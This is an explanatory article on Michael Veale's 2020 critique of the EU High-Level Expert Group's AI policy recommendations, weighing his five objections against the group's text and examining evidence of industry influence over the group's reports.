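# Michael Veale's 2020 critique of the EU expert group's AI policy recommendations

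## The expert group, its two reports and Veale's article

*A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) is a ten-page article by Michael Veale, a scholar of technology law, about the advice the European Union received in 2019 on governing artificial intelligence (AI). The advice came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a 52-person body that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up in June 2018. Veale argued that the group's policy recommendations had significant deficits, starting with how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on. He also argued that the group had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure (systems for data collection, tracking, experimentation and computing) on which today's information economy runs.

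Veale is blunter in *Publications*, the list of work on his website, where he complains of "pervasive technosolutionism", the habit of treating a social problem as one that technology can solve without first asking whether it can. He also mentions a reluctance to talk about funding regulators.

### Why the Commission wanted a group

EU policy documents had mentioned AI since the 1970s, mostly as a field of research worth funding. The number of such documents then jumped, and Niklas and Dencik, in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, counted more than 240 in 2018 alone. In March of that year, the European Commission invited applications for an expert group. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2018), listed three jobs for the group: to advise on building a broad "European AI Alliance" of interested parties, to help carry out the coming AI strategy, and to draft ethics guidelines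 by the end of the year.

In its strategy, which followed on 25 April, the European Commission promised more investment, preparation for AI's effects on work and society, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The ethics guidelines were to be only a first step. The Commission wrote that self-regulation could supply initial benchmarks, but that public authorities had to make sure the rules for AI respected fundamental rights. It also promised to review existing law if necessary, which left binding law possible before the group had met.

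Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group from inside the Commission, gives the fullest account of why the Commission started with ethics. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she pointed out that Denmark, Finland, Britain and Germany all had their own AI ethics projects, as did various international organisations and private initiatives. A company selling across the single market could not tell which code to follow. The Commission gave much the same reason in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it said it wanted "an ethical level playing field across all Member States". Smuha wrote in her own name, but she was defending work she had helped to run, so her account may favour it.

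The group had 23 members from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. It split into two working groups, one on ethics and one on investment and policy, to match its two reports. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the second working group's task included finding measures to strengthen the EU's competitiveness, advising on a research agenda and helping to establish a European network of AI laboratories. Its brief therefore included industrial policy, which helps explain why the resulting report reads that way to critics.

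### The Ethics Guidelines

The group published a draft of its first report on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 contributors over six weeks, and published the final "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are voluntary and are meant for people and organisations that develop, deploy or professionally use AI.

The group uses "Trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with applicable laws, and ethical AI also respects ethical principles and values. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm. The group's draft had named only two components, the first of which combined legal duties with ethical principles. Commenters objected that this confused law with ethics and, at worst, invited "ethics washing", the use of ethics talk to deflect scrutiny or binding rules.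 A small legal task force then separated the two throughout the text.

From EU fundamental rights and international human rights law the group drew four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). From the principles it derived seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
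3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

The last step is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions that practitioners can ask about their own systems. The members had wanted to test the list on a few real cases before releasing it, but they had nine months for the whole report and ran out of time. They published it anyway and opened a pilot phase in June 2019, as Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* reported. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, partly for this purpose, and the final list came out in July 2020, when the mandate ended.

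The Guidelines are voluntary, but some of them are strict. Ethical principles can conflict, and after the consultation the group added a section on trade-offs. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the members wrote, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". They also wrote that nobody may balance human dignity against other goods, and they listed "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. But a developer who ignores the Guidelines breaks no rule unless an existing law covers the same conduct. The group acknowledged this, and stated in the final text that it did not mean the Guidelines to replace present or future regulation.

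### The Policy Recommendations

Veale criticised the AI HLEG's second report, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The group published it on 26 June 2019, less than three months after its first. It addressed the report to EU institutions and Member States, which buy AI systems, hold a great deal of data and set standards for everyone else.

The report contains 33 recommendations, though many of them bundle several proposals together. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders took part in the work, counts over a hundred in its notice *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The group sorted its recommendations under eight headings. Four are areas where it hoped AI would do some good: society at large, the private sector, the public sector, and research and academia. The other four are what it called enablers: data and infrastructure, skills and education,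 governance and regulation, and funding and investment. The group treated infrastructure as something whose availability Europe should improve, whereas Veale's complaint concerns the infrastructure that already underpins the information economy, and the power that goes with it.

Much of the report is about getting more AI built and used in Europe. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, approved of this part, though she thought the group had far too much to say about ethics. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019) praised the plans to retain talent, identify key sectors for applied research and move research results to market. She also liked the regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

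The group also made protective proposals, some of them quite firm. ALLAI's list of the most eye-catching ones starts with a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and includes action against both commercial and state surveillance. The group's warning about state surveillance was more qualified. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes its warning to governments tempted to "secure society" with a pervasive AI surveillance system, which it said would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels".

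Other proposals concern AI systems that identify themselves as such to the people dealing with them, and a right to information about government decisions in which AI played a part. The section on governance and regulation goes furthest. According to Smuha, the group asked policymakers to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" of the Ethics Guidelines. For AI that could significantly affect human lives, it asked them to consider three kinds of legal duty:

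- traceability, so that someone can reconstruct how a system came to its result
- auditability, so that someone other than the developer can inspect it
- oversight *ex ante*, meaning before the system goes into use

Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* adds that the group favoured risk-based governance, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and wanted a comprehensive mapping of the EU laws that already applied to AI.

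The verbs "explore" and "consider" are tentative, but the recommendations that use them still point towards law. This makes it hard to describe the Policy Recommendations as a second set of voluntary ethics guidelines.

The two reports are easy to confuse, and people writing about Veale's article have done so. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, lists him among the critics of the Ethics Guidelines, for saying that they lacked matching governance structures. Veale himself describes the article on his website as a view on the group's "recent guidelines". The confusion matters because the best defence of the Guidelines barely applies to the Policy Recommendations. Smuha argues that the Commission explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so objections to their being non-binding should be directed at the Commission. This seems right, but in the second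 report the group was free to ask for new laws and for regulators with the money to apply them, so its mandate is a much weaker excuse for anything missing there.

### A law in prospect

The group's advice had a better chance of being acted on than most expert advice to governments. Days before the report came out, Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* was already presenting its contents under the heading "An agenda for the next Commission". Ursula von der Leyen, who went on to lead that Commission, promised as a candidate in the summer of 2019 to put forward legislation within her first 100 days in office. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, quotes her pledge that the law would set out "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence".

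Only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws, so a promise from its future president carried weight. The recommendations from the Commission's own experts were an obvious place for officials to start, and anything the experts left out in June 2019 could also be left out of the law. In the first sentence of his abstract, Veale gave the future president's ambition as the reason people had so heavily anticipated the group's report.

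Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019, so Veale's article appeared a little over halfway through the hundred days, before the Commission had announced its plans. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, which set out policy options for discussion. It did not propose the bill that became the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, until April 2021.

### Veale and his article

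In 2020 Veale worked at the Faculty of Laws of University College London and at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, which also funded the article. MIT Technology Review described him that February as a digital policy lecturer. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2019, examines where European data protection law and machine learning fit badly together, and what happens when public bodies try to use machine learning responsibly. For an earlier study, he and two colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning systems in the public sector. The problems they described were often different from those that algorithmic fairness researchers were working on. They worried about colleagues gaming the system, data that changed over time and departments that did not communicate with each other.

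He had also studied what happens when a law isn't enforced. In a paper from the same month as the article, he and four co-authors examined the consent pop-ups on the 10,000 most popular British websites. Of the sites that used one of the five big pop-up suppliers, only 11.8% had pop-ups that met even minimal legal requirements, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, had applied since May 2018. This result probably led him to ask who would fund the regulators.

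Veale was the drafting author of a 2017 report by the Royal Society and the British Academy that, by his account, led the UK government to create its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He and the computer scientist Seda Gürses had also sent a joint response to the consultation on the EU group's earlier guidance. In the article, he thanks Gürses for the phrase "low-level experts".

The journal filed the article under "Reports", but Veale called it an essay in the abstract of his 2019 preprint, which is otherwise nearly identical to the published abstract. "Essay" is the better description because he argues about a selection of the group's proposals, supported by 53 notes. He did not set out to audit all 33 recommendations, and it would be unfair to judge the article as if he had.

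The first 17 of those notes are about Britain. They cover the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Council, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, inquiries in both houses of Parliament, a health service AI laboratory and several official codes of conduct. The EU first appears in note 18. Niklas and Dencik cite the article for this list, using Britain as their example of a country that had set up many different bodies to discuss AI policy. CSPL's *AI in the UK* (2020), a blog post from Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, lists four new institutions at the centre of the national strategy alone, including the Alan Turing Institute.

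The main dates run as follows:

- **28 June 2018:** The expert group holds its first meeting.
- **18 December 2018:** The group publishes the draft Ethics Guidelines.
- **8 April 2019:** The final Ethics Guidelines come out.
- **26 June 2019:** The group publishes the Policy Recommendations.
- **July 2019:** Von der Leyen promises AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.
- **Later in 2019:** Veale posts his preprint.
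- **1 December 2019:** Von der Leyen becomes Commission president.
- **23 January 2020:** Veale's article appears in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

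## Veale's five objections, tested against the group's text

Veale objected to five things in the Policy Recommendations: how the expert group framed the problem, whose expertise it valued, what it overlooked about infrastructure, how little it said about enforcement, and how cautious it became when a proposal touched on power. The group's text supports some of these objections better than others. His objection about enforcement is well supported, for example, but the group said more about surveillance than a reader of his abstract would expect.

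### When not to use AI

Veale thought that good policy would help people see when not to use AI, and that policymakers should define a problem before picking a technology. Suppose a town has a long waiting list for social housing. An AI system might rank the applicants faster, but the list will stay long unless somebody builds more homes. An official who starts by asking how to get more AI into local government could easily miss this.

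Veale draws here on ordinary policy analysis. He cites Eugene Bardach's handbook, in which defining the problem is the first of eight steps, and Robert Hoppe's work on unstructured problems, where people disagree about both the facts and the values at stake. An AI system needs a precise target, such as a score to predict, so whoever commissions one must settle those disagreements first or leave the developer to settle them by accident. Veale also cites James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a history of official schemes that failed because they reduced complicated lives to what administrators could measure.

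The group's headings largely support Veale's point. All 33 are listed in *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, a set of slides by Barry O'Sullivan, who was the group's vice-chair. Heading 6 is about boosting the uptake of AI across sectors, heading 10 describes government as a platform for "catalysing AI development in Europe", and heading 11 is about using public procurement to fund innovation. A public body that follows the last of these buys AI partly to help the companies that make it, which makes it harder for that body to decide that it doesn't need AI.

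The group could also see AI as the remedy for problems that had nothing to do with AI. Smart Cities Dive lists a proposal to fund AI tools that detect bias and prejudice in government decisions. Such tools might well be useful, but if a benefits office's eligibility rules discriminate, somebody still has to change them. Veale cites an article on this subject by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas, "Decentering Technology in Discourse on Discrimination".

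In the group's defence, its brief included competitiveness, and it did name uses of AI that it wanted governments to stop or restrict. ALLAI's list of notable recommendations includes a precautionary approach to "specifically risky AI" and a dialogue with stakeholders about harmful uses. This addresses only half of the objection, though. A hospital can learn from a list of dangerous uses what it must not buy, but many bad purchases are of fairly harmless systems that don't solve the problem. The group could easily have dealt with this, for instance by asking public bodies to compare AI with the alternatives before paying for it.

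Giovanni Sileno published another critique of the same recommendations in the same journal, focusing on how the group understood AI. He thought the group had equated AI with sub-symbolic systems (roughly, those that learn patterns from data rather than follow explicit rules), separated AI too sharply from institutions, and expected progress to level off even though near-disruptive innovation was possible.

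### Professors and "low-level experts"

The group proposed 720 professorial chairs in AI ethics, one for every major European university. Veale asked where the "low-level experts" were, by which he meant labour organisers and the communities that AI is used on. For example, a warehouse union may know more than an ethics professor about how a scheduling system treats its members.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had proposed something similar at a European Parliament seminar three months before the report. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, asked for 12.5% of the investment to go to a European ethics hub and an education network across all European universities. He also wanted experts to keep discussing the Ethics Guidelines on a "less biased and more professional (i.e., academic) level". He was presumably worried about industry, with some reason. But if "professional"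 means "academic", that standard would count against union organisers as much as lobbyists. Veale cites the recording of this seminar, so he probably had the argument in mind.

He also cites research on global environmental assessments, the large scientific reviews of problems such as climate change. The research found that an assessment tends to influence people only if they think it relevant, credible and legitimate. People who had no part in it have less reason to think so. The group's membership is therefore a matter of fairness, but it can also affect how much influence the recommendations have. In a note, Veale singles out two members, the representatives of the digital rights organisation Access Now and of BEUC, an umbrella body for consumer groups.

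Two members of the group later defended the chairs. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they argued that big companies need "independently trained, fully credible ethicists" on their staff, and that political institutions need a new generation trained in philosophy, ethics and AI. They added that the professors could strengthen the links between science and civil society by convening public debates. They complained that the Commission had ignored the proposal.

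The recommendations also mention workers. One heading concerns a human-centric approach to AI at work, and ALLAI lists "worker representation, consultation and co-creation" among the group's proposals. Veale's objection is therefore too strong if it means that the group forgot about workers. It is more convincing as a point about who gets the jobs. The group wanted hundreds of permanent jobs for ethicists, but none of its 33 headings mentions money for unions or community organisations, which would have to do the consulting in their spare time.

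### What lies behind the models

Veale thought the group focused on AI models, the trained components that make predictions, and neglected the data collection, tracking and experimentation behind them.

The experimentation is easy to overlook. A company that runs an online service can show two versions of a page to different users, measure which gets more clicks, and keep that one. It can repeat this continuously without a very sophisticated model, as long as it has many users and controls the software they see. Veale cites Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken on how this style of software development affects privacy, and Karen Yeung on the "hypernudge", her term for steering people by constantly adjusting the choices in front of them.

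A data-sharing scheme should help a company's rivals if the company's power comes from its data. But if that power comes from being able to experiment on millions of people, rivals could have all the data and still be far behind. Veale took the second view more explicitly in a paper first posted in 2023. He argues that data can matter less than the "capacity for experimentation and intervention", which is not simple to open up to others.

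The group mostly took the first view, and its proposals in this part of the report are all for more infrastructure. Recommendation 18 is to develop data management and sharing initiatives, and the other three headings cover support for AI infrastructure across Member States, European leadership in building it, and cybersecurity.

However, the group did say something about existing infrastructure. It asked governments to counter commercial surveillance. In DataEthics' *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations* (2019), Gry Hasselbalch, another member, pointed to the group's work on personal data infrastructure and data asymmetries (some organisations knowing far more than others). But the group said much less about how the surveillance works and who could stop it.

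### Online advertising as a test case

In real-time bidding, software auctions advertising space when someone opens a web page or app. It sends many companies details about the person, often including what they are reading, roughly where they are, and an identifier that links them to earlier visits. The companies' systems predict how the person will respond and bid accordingly, and the winner's advert appears within a fraction of a second.

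AI systems often make the predictions. A company could check its model for bias, document how it works and put a human in charge of it, as the Ethics Guidelines suggest, and the model would still use data that companies had collected by tracking people online.

Veale cites two studies that measured this tracking. In "Tracking the Trackers" (2016), Zhonghao Yu and colleagues used data from 200,000 people in Germany and found that 95% of the pages these people visited sent requests to potential trackers. In "Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem" (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues studied 959,000 apps from the British and American Google Play stores. Most of the apps contained trackers belonging to other companies, and a handful of trackers covered a large share of them.

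The GDPR already applied to all of this. Veale also cites a report on real-time bidding that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), released on 20 June 2019, six days before the group published its recommendations. The ICO found that companies were processing sensitive data, such as health data, without the explicit consent the law requires, but the auctions continued. Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius later concluded that real-time bidding is "structurally difficult to reconcile" with European data protection law, which suggests that better consent forms would not have been enough.

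This example supports Veale's critique best because it combines his points about infrastructure and enforcement. The harm did not depend on a flawed model and was already illegal in Europe, but somebody needed the means to make companies change how their systems work. Advice about trustworthy models would not provide those means, and neither would a new AI law enforced by the same regulators with the same budgets.

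BEUC, which had been represented in the group, came to a similar view. In its *Letter on commercial surveillance* (2022), BEUC described such surveillance as "in the fabric of the digital economy" and asked for strong protections against online tracking and efficient enforcement of the GDPR. These requests fit the group's call to "counter" commercial surveillance, but they also show how much that call left for others to work out.

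### Money for regulators

Veale complains that existing laws go unenforced and that the group did not ask for better-funded regulators. He cites the annual accounts of the ICO and of Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, presumably to compare their resources. He also cites the European Data Protection Board's first overview of how national authorities were applying the GDPR.

The group did address existing law by asking officials to map and evaluate all the EU laws particularly relevant to AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that it also wanted auditing mechanisms for AI systems. But mapping the laws would not show whether anyone applies them, and an audit is of limited use unless someone can act on a bad result.

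The group came closest to Veale's concern in recommendation 29, where it asked policymakers to consider whether existing "institutional structures, competences and capacities" need revision. "Capacities" could include money and staff, and in recommendation 31 the group asked for adequate funding for everything it had proposed. It takes a generous reading to combine the two into a request for better-funded regulators, because the group asked only for a review of capacities, and there is no extra cost to fund until the review finds a shortage.

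Article 52 of the GDPR makes each Member State, rather than the EU, responsible for giving its data protection authority the resources it needs. The group could still have raised the issue, because it addressed its advice to Member States as well as to EU institutions. Telling Member States to meet an obligation they already had would have been one of the less radical proposals in the report.

According to Eurosmart, a trade body for digital security companies, the group wanted regulation based on broad guiding principles. This makes the omission matter more. Principles have advantages when a technology changes quickly, but they also give regulators more work, because regulators have to decide what a principle means for a particular system and then defend that reading against the company's lawyers.

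Access Now also criticised the recommendations, even though its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group. Its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed some steps forward but found that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce the highest human rights standards. Chivot criticised the group from the opposite position, for missing an opportunity to reform the GDPR, whereas Veale argued that Europe had hardly tried enforcing it yet.

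### Power and the word "consider"

Veale also noticed that the group's verbs weaken to "consider" where power is at stake. The headings make this easy to check:

| No. | Subject | How the group begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Use of AI by business | "Boost the uptake" |
| 13 | Research | "Develop and maintain" |
| 27 | Existing EU laws | "Evaluate and potentially revise" |
| 28 | New laws | "Consider the need for" |
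| 29 | Regulators and other institutions | "Consider whether" |
| 30 | A single market for AI | "Establish governance mechanisms" |
| 31 | Money for the group's proposals | "Ensure adequate funding" |

Of the 33 headings in O'Sullivan, only numbers 27, 28 and 29 are tentative, and they are the three about changing laws and institutions. In the other 30, the group gives officials direct instructions. Circiumaru's summary in *Towards European AI* shows that the group also used "consider" for some of its detailed proposals on data and infrastructure.

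"Consider the need" may just be a careful way of writing to the Commission, which normally has to assess the likely effects of a major new law before proposing it. Industry also took the word "consider" seriously. When the group asked policymakers to consider a mandatory assessment for some AI systems, techUK, the British technology trade association, questioned the idea in a response that Wired-Gov published as *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

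Germany's Data Ethics Commission, appointed by the federal government, was more definite in its October 2019 report. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. It proposed no special measures for the lowest level, progressively stricter duties above it, and a complete or partial ban at the top. It also asked for supervisory authorities to have the money, staff and technical means to do their jobs. The commission had the advantage of reporting four months after the EU group and of advising only one country.

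The EU group also made definite recommendations, which is evidence against Veale. It told governments to ban AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals, not just to consider a ban. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) quotes its call for "mandatory self-identification" of AI systems. Eurosmart quotes its demand for "very clear and strict rules" for surveillance that governments carry out for national security or for other purposes "claimed to be" in the public interest, a rather pointed phrase for a group that the Commission had appointed.

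Some of the firm proposals contain adjectives that give governments a way around them. ALLAI lists a recommendation to refrain from "disproportionate" surveillance and another to refrain from "unjustified" tracking and profiling through biometric recognition. Few governments would describe their own surveillance as disproportionate or unjustified, so much depends on who makes that judgment, which again involves regulators and courts.

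Veale is right about the headings, but simply counting uses of "consider" would make the group look more timid than it was. In ALLAI's list, the group asks authorities to "consider the volume of data or data advantages" when they assess market power under competition rules. Here "consider" means "take into account", and the phrase is a useful instruction about how to judge a dominant company. The fairer criticism is that the group used its strongest verb, "ban", for mass scoring and a vaguer one, "counter", for commercial surveillance, on which large companies already depended for their income.

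The group was also concerned about European cloud infrastructure, in a passage that techUK picked out. A company that runs the servers or designs the devices has power because it can often decide who sees what is on them. Veale cites Caspar Bowden's 2013 report to the European Parliament on what American surveillance programmes meant for EU citizens' rights, and an article on how Apple's smartphone security frustrated the FBI. A European cloud would bring more of this power under European law but would not reduce it. Veale also cites work on interoperability, the ability of competing services to work with one another. Interoperability would do more than a European cloud to help customers leave a provider, whether American or European.

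## Industry influence and non-binding ethics: the dispute and the evidence

Veale criticizes what the expert group recommended. Other critics have asked why it gave that advice, and they usually offer two explanations, that industry shaped the advice and that talk about ethics took the place of law. Either could be true without the other. A group run by companies might ask for a binding law that suited them, and a group of philosophers with no company ties might write a voluntary code that delayed legislation for years.

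### Counting the members

The usual count is that 23 of the original 52 members came from industry, a figure Metzinger (2019) also used in his slides for the European Parliament. In *No red lines*, an article about how the group wrote the Ethics Guidelines, Klöver and Fanta counted lobbying associations along with companies and got 26, half of the group. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also found 26 business representatives, but out of 56 people, probably because it included replacements for members who had left. The European Commission (2022) described the final group of 50 in a written answer to a parliamentary question.

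| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, original group | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 | no separate figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| European Commission, final group | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

The original ten civil society members probably included a few public bodies, such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. That would leave about half a dozen organisations like Access Now and BEUC, the two that Veale names. None of these counts supports Access Now's complaint that business representatives were a "majority", but Access Now was right that civil society had only a handful of seats.

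The European Commission had some choice over the group's membership. In its call for applications, it planned for up to 30 members, and EUobserver reports that internal documents show plans for more civil society experts and fewer companies than the final group had. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only after one of its member unions gave up a seat. The Commission says it needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors because the two reports covered many topics.

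Metzinger complained that only four members were philosophers. Even that number depends on who counts as a philosopher, since Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* includes Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law who also works on legal philosophy. Ursula Pachl, who represented BEUC, pointed out to Klöver and Fanta that the group had no academic expert on data protection. By her count, the software company SAP was represented three times, through an employee, a trade association and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

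These figures are a reason to look for industry influence, but they don't prove it. Under its rules, the group would vote only if it could not reach consensus, so holding 23 seats was not the same as having 23 votes. The labels are also an imperfect guide to members' views and ties to industry. Urs Bergmann worked for the online retailer Zalando and helped to write a list of AI uses that Europe should prohibit. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding from big technology companies.

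Two members of the expert group, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, had ties to industry funding. Floridi's Oxford laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft, and Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the money affected their work, and Renda added that Google had played no part in choosing him. Access Now, one of the group's harshest critics, also takes money from technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that funding can have an influence without changing anybody's mind, because academics who dislike the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund.

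The Commission says it scrutinised declarations of interests from the experts who applied in a personal capacity. It refused to release the declarations to EUobserver because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check how well it scrutinised them.

### The "red lines"

The best evidence of industry influence concerns the Ethics Guidelines. The group had asked Metzinger and Bergmann to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. By Metzinger's account in Klöver and Fanta, they held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

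Industry members then objected to the term "non-negotiable". EUobserver reports that the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to walk out unless the group dropped the word. The group's December 2018 draft presented the suggested red lines as examples of "critical concerns". *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 WIRED article, adds that the change appeared to please Microsoft. Microsoft had no seat in the group, but it belonged to one of the group's members, DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association in Brussels.

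Much of the detail comes from Metzinger, who lost this argument. But anyone can check the change of wording, and Pachl gave a similar account of who was behind it. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, wrote that he had worked with Metzinger on some of the text, without success, and shared his disappointment. However, a participant writing for DataEthics.eu said the group had considered "red lines/critical concerns" from the outset, as if the two terms were roughly equivalent. None of these people was a neutral observer. Even AlgorithmWatch, which published the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article, had a seat in the group.

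Metzinger also overstated what the group had lost. He told Klöver and Fanta that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document", yet the final Guidelines describe certain fundamental rights as absolute and give human dignity as an example. The Guidelines did drop the list of uses that those rights forbid. This still matters, because a company can agree that human dignity is absolute and sincerely believe that its face recognition system respects it.

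Academics could also threaten to leave. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote. Smuha confirms that the group argued about this until the last hour of its last meeting, and says that members often did not divide by sector on the most controversial points.

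Smuha also argues that the consensus rule prevented any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. This seems true of adding text. When Google's representative suggested copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the document, the other members refused. But a consensus rule makes it easy to get text removed, at least for members whose departure would embarrass everyone else. This helps whoever wants fewer rules, because deleting a prohibition leaves companies free to do what it would have prohibited, while deleting praise of innovation does them little harm.

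The rules also allowed any member to refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but still the best text in the world on the subject.

### Was the second report "captured"?

In February 2020, when the Commission published its White Paper, MIT Technology Review reported that Veale found it disappointing, coming so soon after a similarly lacklustre report from the expert group. According to the article, the expert group's report "was considered" to be "heavily captured by industry". The second phrase is in quotation marks in the article and appears to be Veale's, but it isn't clear whether he was giving his own opinion or reporting a common one.

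Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes public rules or advice to its own advantage. Metzinger's separate charge of ethics washing, which Veale cites, concerns the purpose the ethics serves rather than who controls the advice.

The red lines episode happened during work on the first report. Veale's article is about the second, for which there is less evidence, though some of it is quite specific. According to Klöver and Fanta, Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals. Preliminary talks had already become heated, and DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl later told EUobserver that the group's advice on regulation was "rather watered-down".

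This may well explain why the headings about new laws and institutions begin with "consider", a word that a consumer advocate and a technology lobbyist could probably both accept in a sentence about legislation. But Pachl was on one side of that negotiation, and Bonefeld-Dahl has not given a detailed account of the other. Her association also failed to keep everything out of the report, which calls for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. One of Metzinger's red lines therefore returned less than three months after the Guidelines, while the companies were still in the group.

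DIGITALEUROPE was much happier with the expert group's last document, published in July 2020, which applied the group's earlier recommendations to healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. In *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), DIGITALEUROPE said the group had found European citizens to be "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". Bonefeld-Dahl's own statement, lower down in the same notice, qualified this with "in most cases". She said that the group's workshops had vindicated a risk-based, sector-by-sector approach, and that the bigger obstacles were shortages of skills, data and digital infrastructure.

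A week earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) had called the association "instrumental" in developing the final assessment list. Trade associations like to tell their members they have been influential, so this is poor evidence of who wrote which parts of the list. It is better evidence that the industry wanted a checklist that companies fill in themselves, existing law for most uses of AI, and new rules only in the rare cases where someone finds a gap.

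### Studies of the group

Researchers have had trouble studying the drafting more closely. Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, asked whether the expert group's members formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

Palladino first used members' CVs and biographies to map the organisations they had in common. Past or present affiliations connected 29 of the 52 members, directly or through other members. Another seven, all from private firms, formed a separate cluster, and the remaining 16 had no such connection to anyone in the group. Civil society associations were most concentrated among those 16, so the organisations with the fewest seats also seem to have arrived with the fewest existing contacts.

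Palladino next collected what the members had written about AI, from before the group existed where possible, and coded the concepts they used. Palladino found suitable texts for 40 members. Of these, 28 said that AI has both potential and risks, 25 wrote of "human-centric" AI, and 22 wrote of human or fundamental rights. They differed only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society members wanted legislation specifically for AI. In the published version, Palladino (2021) concludes that the group was strongly committed to promoting fundamental rights and able to influence the Commission.

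This counts against the crudest version of the capture account, in which companies had no interest in rights and outnumbered the members who did. It has little bearing on Metzinger and Pachl's version, because a company that intends to oppose a ban in a closed meeting can still praise human-centric AI in public, and probably will. The one subject that divided the members is also the subject of the dispute. Palladino could not follow the members' arguments in the meetings because the transcripts were not public.

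Industry can also influence AI ethics after the principles are written. Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, used interviews and internal documents to study how experts in the insurance sector turned general EU ethics principles into workable guidelines. One professional group, which could claim both technical and ethical expertise, got to "solve" the problem and so strengthened its position within the industry. If a committee can agree only on a general principle, someone else has to decide what it means, and that person may work for the industry concerned.

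### Did ethics displace law?

Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* made the critics' case, and one of its two authors, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group. Access Now liked the decision to base the ethical principles on fundamental rights, because this would make them easier to turn into law later. But it objected that the group had defined Trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust and then left out the legal part. The Guidelines tell developers to obey the law but don't go through what it requires of them. Access Now thought that open-ended ethical reflection should come only after a developer had met every legal requirement, and it asked the Commission to work out what those requirements were.

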